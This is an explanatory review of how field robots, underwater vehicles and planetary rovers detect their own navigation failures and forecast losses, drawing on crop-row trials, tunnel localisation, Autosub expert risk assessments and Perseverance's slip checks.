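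### Crop fields: predicting failure on the planned path

Leaves in a mature maize crop often briefly cover a robot's camera or laser scanner, and an alarm at every blocked view would stop the robot constantly. In *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues (2022) present PAAD, a predictor that uses the robot's planned path as well as its sensor readings. The path matters because a robot that is safe driving straight ahead can be in danger if it plans to turn left into the stalks, even when its sensors show the same view.

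PAAD takes a camera image, a laser scan and a drawing of the planned path as it would appear from the camera. A neural network adjusts how much each sensor counts, so a clear laser scan can make up for a leaf over the lens. It then gives a probability of failure for each of the next ten steps, which together cover about 1.8 metres, or three seconds of travel at 0.6 metres a second.

The training data came from ordinary test drives in which the TerraSentia, a four-wheeled robot small enough to fit between crop rows, drove itself through maize. A person stepped in whenever it could no longer continue, and the software recorded each episode as a failure. Ji and colleagues collected data over 4.1 km of these drives in September and October 2020 and set aside two days' data for testing.

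They then ran PAAD on recordings from another 1.3 km of driving with different navigation software. Each predictor raised an alarm only after its output exceeded its threshold three times in a row, so that a single leaf would not trigger one.

| Predictor | Ordinary field, 750 m: failures caught | False alarms | Weedy field, 550 m: failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: laser view 85% blocked | 2 of 3 | 10 | 2 of 8 | over 40 |
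| Camera and planned steering commands | 3 of 3 | 20 | 8 of 8 | over 40 |
| Camera, laser and planned steering commands | 3 of 3 | 7 | 6 of 8 | 19 |
| PAAD | 3 of 3 | 1 | 7 of 8 | 8 |

The camera-based predictor in the second row caught every failure, but in the weeds it raised a false alarm at least every 14 metres. PAAD missed one failure and raised a false alarm about every 69 metres. Ji and colleagues attribute much of the difference to PAAD's use of a drawn path instead of steering commands. Steering commands are noisy on rough ground, and networks trained on them learned to ignore them and rely on the image alone.

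PAAD still performed much worse in weeds. Its false alarms rose from 1.3 to 14.5 per kilometre, and its precision, the share of alarms that were real, fell from 75% to 47%. Precision fell even though failures were more frequent in the weeds, which on its own would have raised it. PAAD caught 10 of only 11 failures, which is compatible with a true recall as low as about 59%, and the counts don't show how far ahead each alarm came.

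PAAD has a known weakness when a leaf covers both sensors at once. Schreiber, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave the network a memory of recent sensor readings and trained it to recognise a blocked sensor (*An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection*). In their examples, a brief blockage no longer triggers an alarm if the row was clear a moment before. The predicted risk rises as the blockage continues, which is sensible because the robot is driving further into ground it hasn't seen.

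On the same 4.1 km of data, the new network raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from PAAD's 0.604 to 0.639. This gain is small, since retraining PAAD on slightly different labels had changed its score by more, from 0.645 in the original paper to 0.604. Schreiber and colleagues did not report a new field trial.

Neither predictor steers the robot. A planner could in principle score many possible paths and take the safest, but this takes too much computation, according to *Do You Know the Way?* (2025), a study of how robots judge which ground they can cross. In *LeCropFollow*, Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues (2026) instead gave the planner the uncertainty directly. Their vision network marks where the crop rows probably are, with a sharp spot when the rows are clear and a wide smear when they aren't. Earlier software kept only the brightest point and discarded the smear,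 so where plants were missing, it steered confidently towards rows that weren't there.

The team compared three systems in a Brazilian maize field. The new system and the earlier camera software used the same vision network, while the third followed the rows using a laser.

| System | Collisions per 74.6 m run (12 runs) | Crossings of an 8.7 m gap without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier camera software | 5.3 | 1 of 15 |
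| Laser row-follower | 6.5 | 8 of 15 |
| Planner that uses the uncertainty | 5.1 | 14 of 15 |

Keeping the uncertainty made a large difference in the gap but almost none along the whole row, where every system hit something about every 11 to 15 metres. Tommaselli and colleagues blame uneven ground, fallen stalks and thick leaves, and note that all three systems did worse than in their original reports, which mostly came from flatter and more uniform fields. Their system doesn't assess its own competence in the sense used here, since it raises no alarm and never stops to request help. With collisions this frequent, a failure predictor such as PAAD would have many failures to predict.

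### Underground: when the walls are too smooth

Satellite signals don't reach a mine or a cave, so a robot there usually tracks its position by laser. It compares each new scan with its map and looks for the shift that lines up the two. For each measured point, the software calculates how far the point lies from the nearest wall on the map, and it tries to make the total as small as possible:

mismatch = sum of (nᵢ · (pᵢ + t − qᵢ))²

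Here pᵢ is a measured point, qᵢ is the matching point on the map, nᵢ is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the wall, and t is the shift that the software has to find. Whether it can find t depends on the matrix

A = sum of nᵢnᵢᵀ

Each eigenvalue of A measures how steeply the mismatch rises when the software slides the scan in a particular direction. The walls fix the robot's position in directions with a large eigenvalue, but not in those where the eigenvalue is near zero.

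Suppose a robot drives east along a straight tunnel with smooth, parallel walls, and its scanner measures 500 points on them. Every arrow points due north or due south, so it has no eastward part. The matrix is

A = [0 0; 0 500]

with eigenvalues of 0 and 500. Sliding the scan 10 centimetres north raises the mismatch by 500 × 0.1² = 5. Sliding it 10 centimetres east, or 50 metres east, changes nothing. The software can place the robot accurately between the walls but has no idea how far along the tunnel it is. A smooth round pipe is worse, because the robot's roll about the pipe's axis is also unknown.

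The software can detect the problem from the eigenvalue, which it can calculate before using the match. Checking how well the scan fits doesn't reveal the problem, because the scan fits perfectly everywhere. If the software starts by assuming the robot hasn't moved, it will find an excellent match at the old position and report that the robot is standing still.

In a real tunnel the smallest eigenvalue is never exactly zero. The expected error in a direction is roughly the scanner's noise divided by the square root of the eigenvalue. With noise of 2 centimetres, the error in the robot's position between the walls is about a millimetre. If the software misjudges the angle of each patch of wall by about 2 degrees at random, each arrow perpendicular to the wall gains a small component along the tunnel, and the lower eigenvalue rises from 0 to 500 × sin²(2°), or about 0.6. The formula then gives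 an error along the tunnel of less than 3 centimetres, although the walls still contain no information about the robot's position in that direction. Designers therefore have to set the alarm threshold well above the value that noise alone can produce, and the right setting depends on the scanner and the number of points.

The usual fallback is to discard only the part of the position estimate that the laser can't determine from the tunnel walls. Ji Zhang, Michael Kaess and Sanjiv Singh of Carnegie Mellon University described this method in 2016. The robot still uses the laser to correct its position across the tunnel, but measures its movement along the tunnel with another source, such as its wheels, a camera or inertial sensors. The robot can keep going, but errors build up. If the wheels mismeasure distance by 2%, the position estimate is off by 4 metres after 200 metres.

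An error of that size mattered in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021. Robots searched mines, an unfinished nuclear power station and a cavern for objects such as backpacks and dummies, and a team scored only if it reported an object's position to within 5 metres. Several teams published systems that switched between sensors. Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, monitored several sources of motion estimates and used the best one that still seemed to be working as the starting point for matching each laser scan. Team CERBERUS, which won the final, combined ordinary and thermal cameras with laser scanning and switched to the camera-based estimate when the laser match was poorly constrained.

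DARPA had surveyed the objects' positions, which gave these teams an independent check on where their robots were, and most field trials lack one. But a score for objects found depends on the whole system, including the driving and radio links, and it doesn't measure how often a switch between sensors was correct.

Switching also requires a second sensor that works. Tunnels are often dark and dusty, which affects cameras, and wheels slip on mud. In the cave flights reported in *Rapid Quadrotor Navigation in Diverse Environments using an Onboard Depth Camera*, air from a drone's rotors stirred up dust beneath its downward camera. The software treated the moving dust as the ground, so its estimate of the drone's position drifted. The drone was carrying out a stopping manoeuvre at the time and followed the manoeuvre's path into the floor. Stopping is a drone's standard safe response to uncertainty,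 but it relies on a good position estimate.

### Why field results are worse and harder to score

Indoors, the Husky robot with introspective perception completed all 31 of its tasks. No outdoor trial comes close to that, partly because several things go wrong at once outdoors. A robot in a weedy field has blocked sensors, slipping wheels and plants in its path, so a predictor trained on one of these problems has to handle all three. The task also changes with the season. Maize that a robot can drive through easily in June may cover its camera in September.

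Even so, failures are rare enough that collecting a useful number requires long trials. Saxena and colleagues walked 20 km to collect 825 alarms. A drone that needs one intervention every 1,200 metres must fly 24 km to record 20 interventions, which is still too few to measure recall precisely. Failures occur sooner on harder terrain, but testing there also inflates precision.

Field trials also often lack reliable ground truth. Daftry and colleagues used stereo cameras to check the training images but had no such reference during the flight tests, so they could only guess from the video why an alarm had sounded. On the road, the laser used to check the pedestrian detector also made mistakes. Some studies leave failures out of their main figures. *A Vision-Based Navigation System for Arable Fields* (2023) reports that a robot left its crop row four times in 4.5 km and a person had to take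 over, once after a wheel got stuck in a pothole. The accuracy figures exclude all four incidents. The paper describes the effect on those figures as negligible, which is probably true of an average steering error, but the takeovers are the most important result for assessing competence. *Autonomous Vineyard Exploration using LiDAR Sensing* (2026) similarly notes that two earlier vineyard studies concentrated on how accurately robots navigated, not on how they failed in bad seasonal conditions.

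Human intervention is the hardest problem, because when a pilot takes over a drone two metres from a tree, nobody learns whether it would have turned in time. Researchers usually count the intervention as a failure. Rabiee and colleagues, for example, let their planner treat an intervention by a person or a supervising sensor as a sign that the robot had failed. This makes a drone look worse when its pilot is nervous, and a predictor trained on such labels partly learns to predict the pilot's behaviour. The crop-row data are less affected, because the person was supposed to step in only once the robot could not continue. Waiting that long is usually acceptable at walking pace among maize stalks.

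Interventions after an alarm distort the score more. Suppose a robot raises 20 alarms in a season, the operator takes over every time, and the robot also fails three times without warning. The season's log would be the same whether all 20 alarms were false or all were real, but precision and recall would both be zero in the first case, while in the second precision would be 100% and recall 87% (20 out of 23).

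Ji and colleagues ran their predictor on recordings, so its alarms couldn't change what happened. They could count misses and false alarms, but couldn't find out whether stopping or backing up would have saved the robot. Daftry and Saxena let the drone act on its alarms, which tested its avoidance manoeuvres in real woodland, but they could no longer tell whether an alarm was false or had prevented a crash. Distance between interventions depends on both the alarms and the manoeuvres. It can rise because either is good, or because the drone is so cautious that it spends much of its flight sliding sideways.

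An operator could get both kinds of evidence by ignoring a few alarms chosen at random. If the robot with 20 alarms carried on after five of them and failed twice, the best estimate would be eight real alarms out of 20. Precision would then be about 40% and recall 8 out of 11, or 73%, though five trials would give only rough figures. A farm robot moving at 0.6 metres a second would probably survive this test, but a drone flying among trees might not, and on a public road ignoring a real alarm could injure a pedestrian.

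## Mission records and losses of underwater vehicles

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) usually works where nobody can see it or take the controls. Satellite signals don't pass through seawater, so the vehicle has to track its own position and communicate by sound. Sound carries only short messages, and some never arrive. In *AUV Sentry on NA165*, Zaccaria describes a very deep dive on which engineers from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution could locate their vehicle, Sentry, but received no status updates from it. They changed the acoustic settings before the next dives.

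In open water, an AUV in trouble can drop a weight, float to the surface and signal a ship. Under ice, floating up pins it against the underside. Katlein (2023) notes in *Under-ice positioning* that a crew may be able to cut a disabled vehicle out of sea ice, but not from beneath an ice shelf, the floating edge of a glacier, which can be hundreds of metres thick. The vehicle's return therefore depends on good estimates of its position and condition, and a survey is useful only if the instruments have also worked.

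### Position error between fixes

At the surface, an AUV gets its position from satellites. After it dives, its software measures speed and heading and adds up the distance travelled. Many vehicles measure speed with a Doppler velocity log, which sends sound to the seabed and calculates speed from the echo's change in pitch.

A constant heading error of 2 degrees puts the vehicle 1,000 × sin(2°), or about 35 metres, to one side of its estimated position for each kilometre travelled. A speed error of 0.6% adds 6 metres of error along the track. The two errors are at right angles, so the total is √(35² + 6²), or about 35.5 metres per kilometre, nearly all of it from the heading. Both error figures come from *DVL Integration With Autonomous Underwater Gliders for Navigation* (Billings, Phung and Camilli, 2025). The paper treats 2 degrees as a cautious estimate for its vehicle and takes the 0.6%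 from the velocity log's manual.

The position error grows much more slowly if the heading error is random rather than constant. The table compares a constant heading error of 2 degrees with a new random error of the same typical size every second, for a vehicle moving at 0.7 metres a second.

| Distance since the last fix | Constant error | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 35 m | 0.9 m |
| 10 km | 350 m | 3 m |
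| 100 km | 3.5 km | 9 m |

Software that mistakes the constant error for random noise will therefore estimate the position error at about 1 metre after the first kilometre, when it is actually 35 metres. Taking more readings lowers the estimate without reducing the actual error. A consistency check can't help until the vehicle gets a position from an outside source, such as a satellite fix or an acoustic beacon, to compare with its own.

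A constant heading error largely cancels on a trip out and back. The vehicle's actual route is a rotated copy of the planned one, so it ends in the right place, although every measurement along the way is recorded at the wrong position. But heading errors don't stay constant near the poles. Katlein reports that within 500 nautical miles of the magnetic pole, a compass can drift by more than 180 degrees in ten minutes. Fibre-optic gyroscopes solve much of this problem, but systems that use them cost well over €100,000 and usually fit only in larger vehicles.

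Billings and colleagues measured the position errors of a glider, a vehicle that moves mainly by changing its buoyancy, in the Arctic in August 2023. On nine dives of 0.4 to 3.1 km, the position error at the surface ranged from 4% to 20% of the distance travelled, with a distance-weighted average of 11%. The researchers estimated that the sources of error they knew about added up to 5–10% or more. A vehicle that reported an error of 10% would have underestimated its actual error on four of the nine dives.

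The researchers drew up that error budget after the dives. To test a vehicle's own estimate of its position error, engineers would have to record the estimate just before surfacing and compare it with the first satellite fix. They would need enough dives to see whether the estimated range contains the true position as often as it should. The fix is an imperfect reference because the vehicle can drift before receiving it. On one dive the fix came 45 seconds after the glider surfaced, and drift in that time accounts for about 18 of the 141 metres of measured error.

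When the velocity log's confidence reading for seabed tracking was low, the glider's software switched to speed measured against the surrounding water, corrected for estimated currents. On one dive of about a kilometre in worsening seas, switching kept the error in the final position to 37 metres, compared with more than 100 metres for seabed tracking alone. However, all nine dives took place within range of the seabed. In deeper water, nothing would have corrected the errors in the estimated currents. This matters because the team eventually wants gliders to cover hundreds of kilometres under ice without surfacing.

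How much navigation error a vehicle can tolerate depends on how it returns. A hole cut in the ice is often only slightly larger than the vehicle, so some vehicles steer towards an acoustic beacon for the last stretch. This works only if the accumulated error is smaller than the beacon's range. If the range is 1 km, a vehicle that drifts 110 metres per kilometre travelled can go about 9 km before its expected error exceeds it.

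The hole may also move with the ice. Katlein gives typical drift speeds for sea ice of 0.1 to 0.5 knots, or about 4 to 22 km a day. A vehicle that measures its speed against the ice overhead can stay close to its hole, but its velocity log can't detect the ice rotating. Its inertial sensors may then disagree with the log even though both are working, and a consistency check could reject the reading the vehicle needs.

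### Rating sonar images and repeating poor tracks

Navies use AUVs to search for mines, running them in long parallel tracks over the seabed. Many of these vehicles carry synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes received at successive positions as if they had all reached one long antenna. The images are very detailed, but only if the software has an estimate of the vehicle's movement between pulses that is accurate to within a small fraction of a wavelength, which is about 15 millimetres at 100 kilohertz.

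The software can judge the quality of its data from the echoes. Parts of the receiver occupy nearly the same position on two successive pulses, so they should record nearly the same echo. If ρ is the correlation between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

signal-to-noise ratio = ρ / (1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.9 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 9, while a correlation of 0.5 means the noise is as strong as the signal. The software can mark stretches with a low ratio, and the vehicle can cover them again before it leaves the area. The Norwegian HUGIN vehicles carry this type of sonar, as does MUSCLE, which NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation has used to develop surveys that adapt to the sonar data.

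A hypothetical example shows the value of rating image quality accurately. Suppose a vehicle detects 95% of mines in good images and 50% in poor ones, and 15% of its images are poor, so it detects about 88% of the mines overall. A navy that assumed all the images were good would expect to miss 5 mines in 100 but would miss nearly 12. If the software recognised two-thirds of the poor stretches and the vehicle got good images of them on a second pass, detection would rise to about 93%.

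Repeating a track in the same direction may not help, because a current that pushed the vehicle sideways the first time will probably do so again. A new heading can work better. The rating also covers only image quality, and a mine buried in mud or hidden behind a boulder can be absent from a sharp picture. To find out whether good ratings predict good detection, a navy has to lay dummy mines in known positions and compare detection results from stretches with high and low ratings.

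### Health monitors and unnecessary aborts

An onboard health monitor compares readings such as battery voltage, depth and moisture inside the hull with fixed limits. If a reading crosses its limit, the software can abort the mission within seconds. In April 2025, a log from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California (MBARI, 2025) recorded four water alarms from a vehicle's bow in just over a second. The software immediately activated a burn wire, which releases a weight so that the vehicle rises.

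The log doesn't establish that water had entered. Another log, from MBARI (2026), records an abort that February for an "environmental failure", with a pressure of 14.8 pounds per square inch, humidity of 32% and a temperature of 26°C. Those readings would be normal in an office, but engineers often pump some air out of a hull before a dive so that a return to normal pressure reveals a leak. If they had done so here, the normal pressure would be the warning. Neither log shows whether the vehicle was at sea or on a workbench, so the logs are evidence of how such monitors act but not of how often they are right.

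As in field trials, nobody can know how an aborted mission would have ended, so false alarms are hard to count. Opening the hull can show whether there was a leak, but electrical faults are harder to confirm. Autosub3, a British research vehicle, once aborted to the surface because its internal network failed. Much later, tests found badly crimped joints in the wiring. The fault was real, but nobody knows whether the vehicle would have completed the mission anyway.

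Adding sensors also adds false alarms. If a vehicle has 20 independent checks and each raises an average of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the vehicle will have one every 50 hours on average, and a 24-hour mission will have a 38% chance of at least one. A false alarm in open water wastes some ship time, but under ice it can lead to the loss of the vehicle.

The right response to an alarm depends on where the vehicle is. If one leak alarm in four is real, and a real leak sinks the vehicle nine times in ten when it tries to travel home, ignoring the alarm carries about a 23% risk of losing the vehicle. In open water, surfacing might carry a risk of 1%, so the vehicle should surface. When experts considered Autosub3's network abort as if it had happened under an ice shelf, the more pessimistic group put the chance of losing the vehicle at 84%. At that level of risk, the vehicle should keep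 going and head for open water.

Katlein recommends that vehicles under ice go back along the route they came by, or wait at an agreed place for instructions. The Canadian vehicle Theseus did the latter in 1996, according to Marine Technology Magazine (2016). Near the end of its return trip, it failed to home in on an acoustic beacon and parked under the ice. Because it had stopped within telemetry range, its operators were able to send it an instruction, and it returned to its launch hole after a run of 350 km.

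### How people forecast the loss of Autosub3

People, rather than the vehicles themselves, made the best-documented forecasts of underwater vehicle loss. On 16 February 2005, Autosub2 failed to return from beneath the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. It was about 15 km from the open sea, under 250 metres of ice. The inquiry recommended a formal risk assessment before future campaigns. The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, which built Autosub2 and its successor, Autosub3, wanted to send Autosub3 under another ice shelf.

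Autosubs had made too few missions under ice for engineers to estimate the risk of loss from how many came back, so they asked experts to judge how dangerous each past fault would have been there. In *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) acknowledge criticism of earlier assessments, in which Griffiths, who worked closely with the Autosub team, had made the judgments himself and allowed only a few possible values, such as 0, 0.25 and 1. The new procedure used outside experts, who could give any probability and had to explain it.

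Brito and Griffiths (2009) report in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* that the vehicle had 67 faults over about 2,200 km, or one every 32 km. For each fault, experts estimated the probability that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. People from Southampton judged the few most recent faults.

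The published results cover eight outside experts, who disagreed widely about how likely a fault was to lead to loss. Their individual averages ranged from 7% to 39% under an ice shelf and from 0.2% to 7% in open water. Brito and Griffiths divided the experts into optimists and pessimists for each environment and averaged each group separately, which kept the disagreement visible.

They then turned the judgments into a probability of surviving a given distance. Their formula extends the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method in medical studies of survival:

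S(r) = product of (1 − Pᵢ / nᵢ), over all faults that occurred before distance r

Here Pᵢ is the judged probability that fault i would lead to loss, and nᵢ is the number of cases in the record that lasted at least as far as the fault. Suppose 40 cases reached 10 km, where one developed a fault with an 80% chance of causing loss. The estimated probability of survival is then multiplied by 1 − 0.8/40, or 0.98. If the same fault also occurred at 100 km, where only 10 cases remained, the factor would be 1 − 0.8/10, or 0.92. Multiplying the two factors gives about a 90% chance of surviving beyond 100 km. A fault far into a mission lowers the estimate more because fewer cases lasted that far.

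Based on the optimists' judgments, the estimated chance of survival under an ice shelf fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km and by 2 points in the next 70. This suggested running the vehicle in open water at the start of each mission and sending it under the ice only if nothing went wrong. A vehicle that survived the first 30 km would have about a 98% chance of surviving the next 70 km under ice.

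The centre's director set an acceptable risk for each of four versions of the planned campaign under Pine Island Glacier. The table compares those limits with the first forecasts and gives the monitored distance needed to meet each limit, as the planners later calculated. Fast ice is sea ice attached to the coast.

| Planned missions | Acceptable risk of loss | Optimists' forecast | Pessimists' forecast | Monitored distance |
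|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 10% | 26% | 56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, fast ice | 17% | 40% | 81% | 33 km |
| Full set, no sea ice | 20% | 53% | 86% | 43 km |
| Full set, fast ice | 23% | 64% | 96% | 48 km |

Brito and Griffiths also changed the calculation by removing mission 402's faults from the history, because engineers had redesigned the actuator that flooded on that mission. But the propulsion motor had also been deteriorating on mission 402, and a new actuator would not have fixed that. If they removed that fault too, the revised forecast was too optimistic. They also assumed that the vehicle would complete ten further 5-km missions without a fault. Brito and Dawson (2020) later pointed out that nobody had examined how reliably experts judge whether a repair will work, although risk forecasts depend heavily on such judgments.

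### How the forecast compared with the record

Autosub3 went to Pine Island Glacier in January 2009 and completed three missions under the ice without serious trouble. On the next mission, number 431, its collision avoidance failed 55 km inside the ice cavity and it struck the ice, damaging its nose. The software aborted the mission, and the vehicle navigated to its rendezvous point in open water rather than dropping its ballast and floating up.

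The scientists wanted two more missions, because Autosub3 had discovered an undersea ridge about 300 metres high. Three Southampton experts judged that an incident like the collision had a 58% chance of causing loss. Adding this to the record, the team fitted a smooth survival curve:

S(x) = exp(−(x / 3055)^0.5716)

where x is the distance in kilometres. For a vehicle that has already survived a monitored distance,

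risk = 1 − S(total distance) / S(monitored distance)

Brito and Griffiths report a risk of loss of about 5% per mission, or 9% across the two missions, for 100 km under ice after 48 km of monitoring. Their published curve gives those figures if the 100 km includes the monitored distance. For 100 km under ice after the monitoring, a total of 148 km, the curve gives about 8% per mission and 15% across both. The longer distance seems closer to what happened, since the next science mission covered 157 km, about 110 km of it under the ice. Even 15% was below the 20% that the director had accepted for the full set of missions without sea ice, and he authorised the two missions.

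Autosub3 completed both and survived the campaign, travelling 510 km under the ice shelf. This is consistent with the forecast but does little to confirm it, because a vehicle with a 30% risk of loss would still return 70% of the time, compared with 91% for one with a 9% risk. Ruling out a risk above 20% with 95% confidence would take 14 such campaigns without a loss.

The collision is more informative because nearly all the faults used to make the forecast came from open-water campaigns, where there was no ice to hit. The survival curve also assumes that risk per kilometre falls as a mission goes on, because most of the recorded faults occurred early. But the campaign's worst incident happened deep under the ice, well beyond the monitored distance in the original plan. Monitoring the vehicle in open water could reveal a faulty motor or a leak, but not whether its collision avoidance would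 work under rough ice. The procedure gave the director a clear basis for his decision, but it probably underestimated hazards that occur only under ice.

### When the vehicle chooses its own route

Autosub3's planners knew the approximate length and location of each mission before it began. A fixed route is easier to assess, but it can become dangerous during the mission. *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (Pebody, 2008) describes how Autosub2 was returning from a 144-km mission under Arctic ice on 22 August 2004 when it met a deep ridge of ice that had drifted across its path. The vehicle survived but disappeared in Antarctica six months later. The ability to plan a way around such an obstacle should make a vehicle safer.

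With Autosub3's updated curve and 48 km of monitoring, the forecast risk for 60 km under ice is about 5%. If an adaptive vehicle adds 40 km to follow an interesting current, the risk rises to about 8%, although no person has approved the longer route. The curve depends only on distance, so the estimate would be the same whether the extra 40 km lay in a wide cavity or close beneath jagged ice.

The consequences of a fault depend on where it happens. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* describes a way to adjust the experts' judgments for new conditions. It starts with their estimates for a standard case, in which ice up to 2 metres thick covers half the sea and the support ship can break through it. A network of linked probabilities then raises or lowers the estimated danger of each fault according to the ice's thickness and coverage and the ship's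 capability.

A vehicle could run a similar calculation before each change of route. Its owner would then approve a limit instead of a list of missions, such as a maximum risk for the whole dive or a maximum distance from open water. The vehicle would have to stay within that limit even when its measurements suggested something interesting farther under the ice. But the calculated risk would still depend on people's judgments about past faults and on the vehicle's estimate of its position and the ice around it. If that position were wrong by 10 km, the vehicle could do the calculation correctly but for the wrong route.

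### Losses without a log

When Autosub2 disappeared, its emergency beacon still gave the team its position, but nobody could reach it (National Oceanography Centre, *Missing in Action*). Strutt (2006) concluded in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* that a technical failure had caused the loss but could not identify which one. The inquiry judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely.

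Those two explanations call for different remedies. If an abort command trapped the vehicle, engineers should examine the health monitor and the choice of fallback. If the power failed, they should improve the batteries and wiring, and a better health monitor might not have helped. The inquiry estimated a 52% chance that the underlying fault arose during manufacture or assembly and a 25% chance that it arose during maintenance. These figures are also people's judgments, but they gave the team a reason to prioritize more careful checks of connectors and wiring.

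The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* reports that Ran, a seven-metre Swedish vehicle, did not appear at its rendezvous after the expedition's last planned dive. Searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing. The university dates the loss to January 2024, while the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration dates it to the first weekend of February and believes Ran is still under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica.

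Ran's operators had prepared carefully, starting each series of dives outside the ice and near the seabed and moving closer to the underside of the ice in stages. In 2022 Ran travelled more than 1,000 km under Dotson over 27 days, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. The team recalled that more than 40 missions under ice had given them confidence (University of Gothenburg article, reprinted in modified form in the University of Houston's EAS Newsletter). But 40 safe returns in a row are compatible with a risk of loss as high as 7% per mission, which would give another five missions about a 30% chance of at least one loss.

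Investigators can explain a loss much more clearly when the vehicle is recovered. Autosub3 later went missing in the Celtic Sea, and a ship retrieved it from the seabed a few weeks afterwards. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* explains that a faulty navigation sensor had sent it the wrong way, and that it hit the seabed and became tangled in an abandoned fishing net. If it had vanished under ice, investigators might have known only that it had missed its rendezvous.

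Wreckage can show that a vehicle was lost without showing why. Nereus, a deep-diving American vehicle, stopped responding during a dive in 2014. According to a timeline from UNOLS, an organisation that coordinates US research ships, the crew repeatedly sent abort commands without effect. Nearly 13 hours after the first recorded command, they saw debris on the surface, which proved to be pieces of the vehicle. The debris and the images Nereus had sent before contact ended were enough to show that it had broken up, and engineers began a separate analysis to find the most likely cause.

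Missing logs can also make a health monitor look much better or worse than it is. Suppose 20 vehicles develop serious leaks and only ten return. Their logs show that the monitor warned of the leak nine times, so its recall appears to be 90%. The other ten logs were lost with the vehicles, so the true recall is unknown. If the monitor gave no warning on the lost vehicles, its recall is 9 out of 20, or 45%. If it warned on all ten, but they surfaced in response and became trapped under ice, its recall is 19 out of 20, or 95%, and the fallback of surfacing caused the losses.

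The number of losses is easier to establish, although even that can change. Griffiths and Trembanis report that eight of the first ten Seagliders, an early type of underwater glider, were lost, compared with two of the next twelve by September 2005. The improvement might be smaller than it looks because the later vehicles may have spent less time at sea. In 2007, the maker of the REMUS vehicles believed that none of the roughly 150 it had built was permanently lost, but only because someone had recently found one that had been missing for ten months. Practices that prevent losses can also hide failures. Katlein estimates that about half of the published surveys by smaller vehicles under ice used a safety line, so operators might simply have pulled the vehicle back after a navigation error that would otherwise have caused its loss.

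Without a log, investigators can also settle on a plausible explanation too soon. *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems*, which draws on two detailed investigations and failure data from 205 glider operations, warns that users may accept the first explanation they consider. It proposes listing the possible causes as branches of a tree and giving each a probability. This keeps less obvious causes under consideration in the next round of repairs, although it doesn't recover the missing evidence.

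Ran's replacement is due this winter. The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* says Ran II will have improved navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies". Both address plausible causes of the loss, but without Ran or its log, nobody can tell whether either would have prevented the loss.

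## Operating records and accident inquiries for planetary rovers, aircraft and landers

A spacecraft that crashes on Mars or the Moon is even harder to recover than a vehicle lost under ice. But it usually transmits data until shortly before impact, so investigators can reconstruct some of these losses almost second by second. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has also published detailed records of a Mars rover that has stopped itself many times and is still driving. Radio signals take several minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so operators on Earth cannot take over when something goes wrong.

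### How a rover checks for slipping wheels

When a rover's wheels slip, counting their turns overstates how far it has travelled. Perseverance, which landed on Mars in February 2021, therefore measures its movement from images, a method called visual odometry. About once a metre, it photographs the ground with a pair of cameras. The software picks out distinctive points, such as the edges of pebbles, and calculates their positions in three dimensions. It then finds the same points in the next pair of images and works out how the rover must have moved. Comparing that movement with the turning of the wheels gives the slip:

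slip = 1 − (distance measured from images / distance the wheels turned)

If the wheels turn far enough to cover 1 metre and the images show 40 centimetres of progress, the slip is 60%. The rover stops if slip exceeds a limit its operators have set. It also normally stops if the image measurement keeps failing, because the slip is then unknown and the rover could be digging itself into sand.

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance had driven 42.3 km by 11 December 2025, over 99% of it with visual odometry. The rover was free to choose its way around obstacles for 75% of the distance. For another 23%, it followed a path sent from Earth without acting on any hazards in its images. The paper describes over 90% of the driving as autonomous, which is higher than the figure its own breakdown gives.

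Perseverance's image measurement succeeded 99.83% of the time, but 34 of its failures, or 42% of the mission's total, occurred on one 75-metre stretch in late 2024. The ground there was so featureless that the software often found too little to track. At roughly one measurement a metre, nearly half the measurements on that stretch failed, compared with about one in 1,000 elsewhere. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how the method will work on new terrain.

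The failures stopped two drives in a row. For the third attempt, the rover's planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The ground had also proved firm. Measurements kept failing for the first 26 metres of the drive, then returned to normal when the rover reached more varied ground.

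Field researchers rarely get to test what happens when a robot carries on despite an alarm, but this case comes close. The rover crossed the rest of the bland ground safely, so the two stops were probably false alarms. But the planners knew that only because the stops had given them time to examine the ground.

Earlier that autumn, the rover had stopped for a better reason on Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. Its planners expected an easy climb, since the slope looked like ground they had crossed before, but the surface was so loose that many drives ended early, even after the team raised the slip limits. The planners tried driving across the slope and backwards, and eventually reached firmer ground where rocks showed through. At another sandy site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, so a metre of wheel movement produced less than 6 centimetres of progress, and the science team gave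 up on that target. In both places the software had measured a real problem that people had not foreseen from the images.

A limit can also be too strict from the start. When Perseverance landed, its self-driving software was set not to drive the rover up slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's poor performance in pure sand on Earth. The limit was not a problem on the crater floor, but from 20 March to 24 May 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks prevented any self-driving. Engineers ran simulations to check that a higher limit was safe, and the rover later drove itself up slopes of more than 20 degrees.

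### Stopping because the rover may be off course

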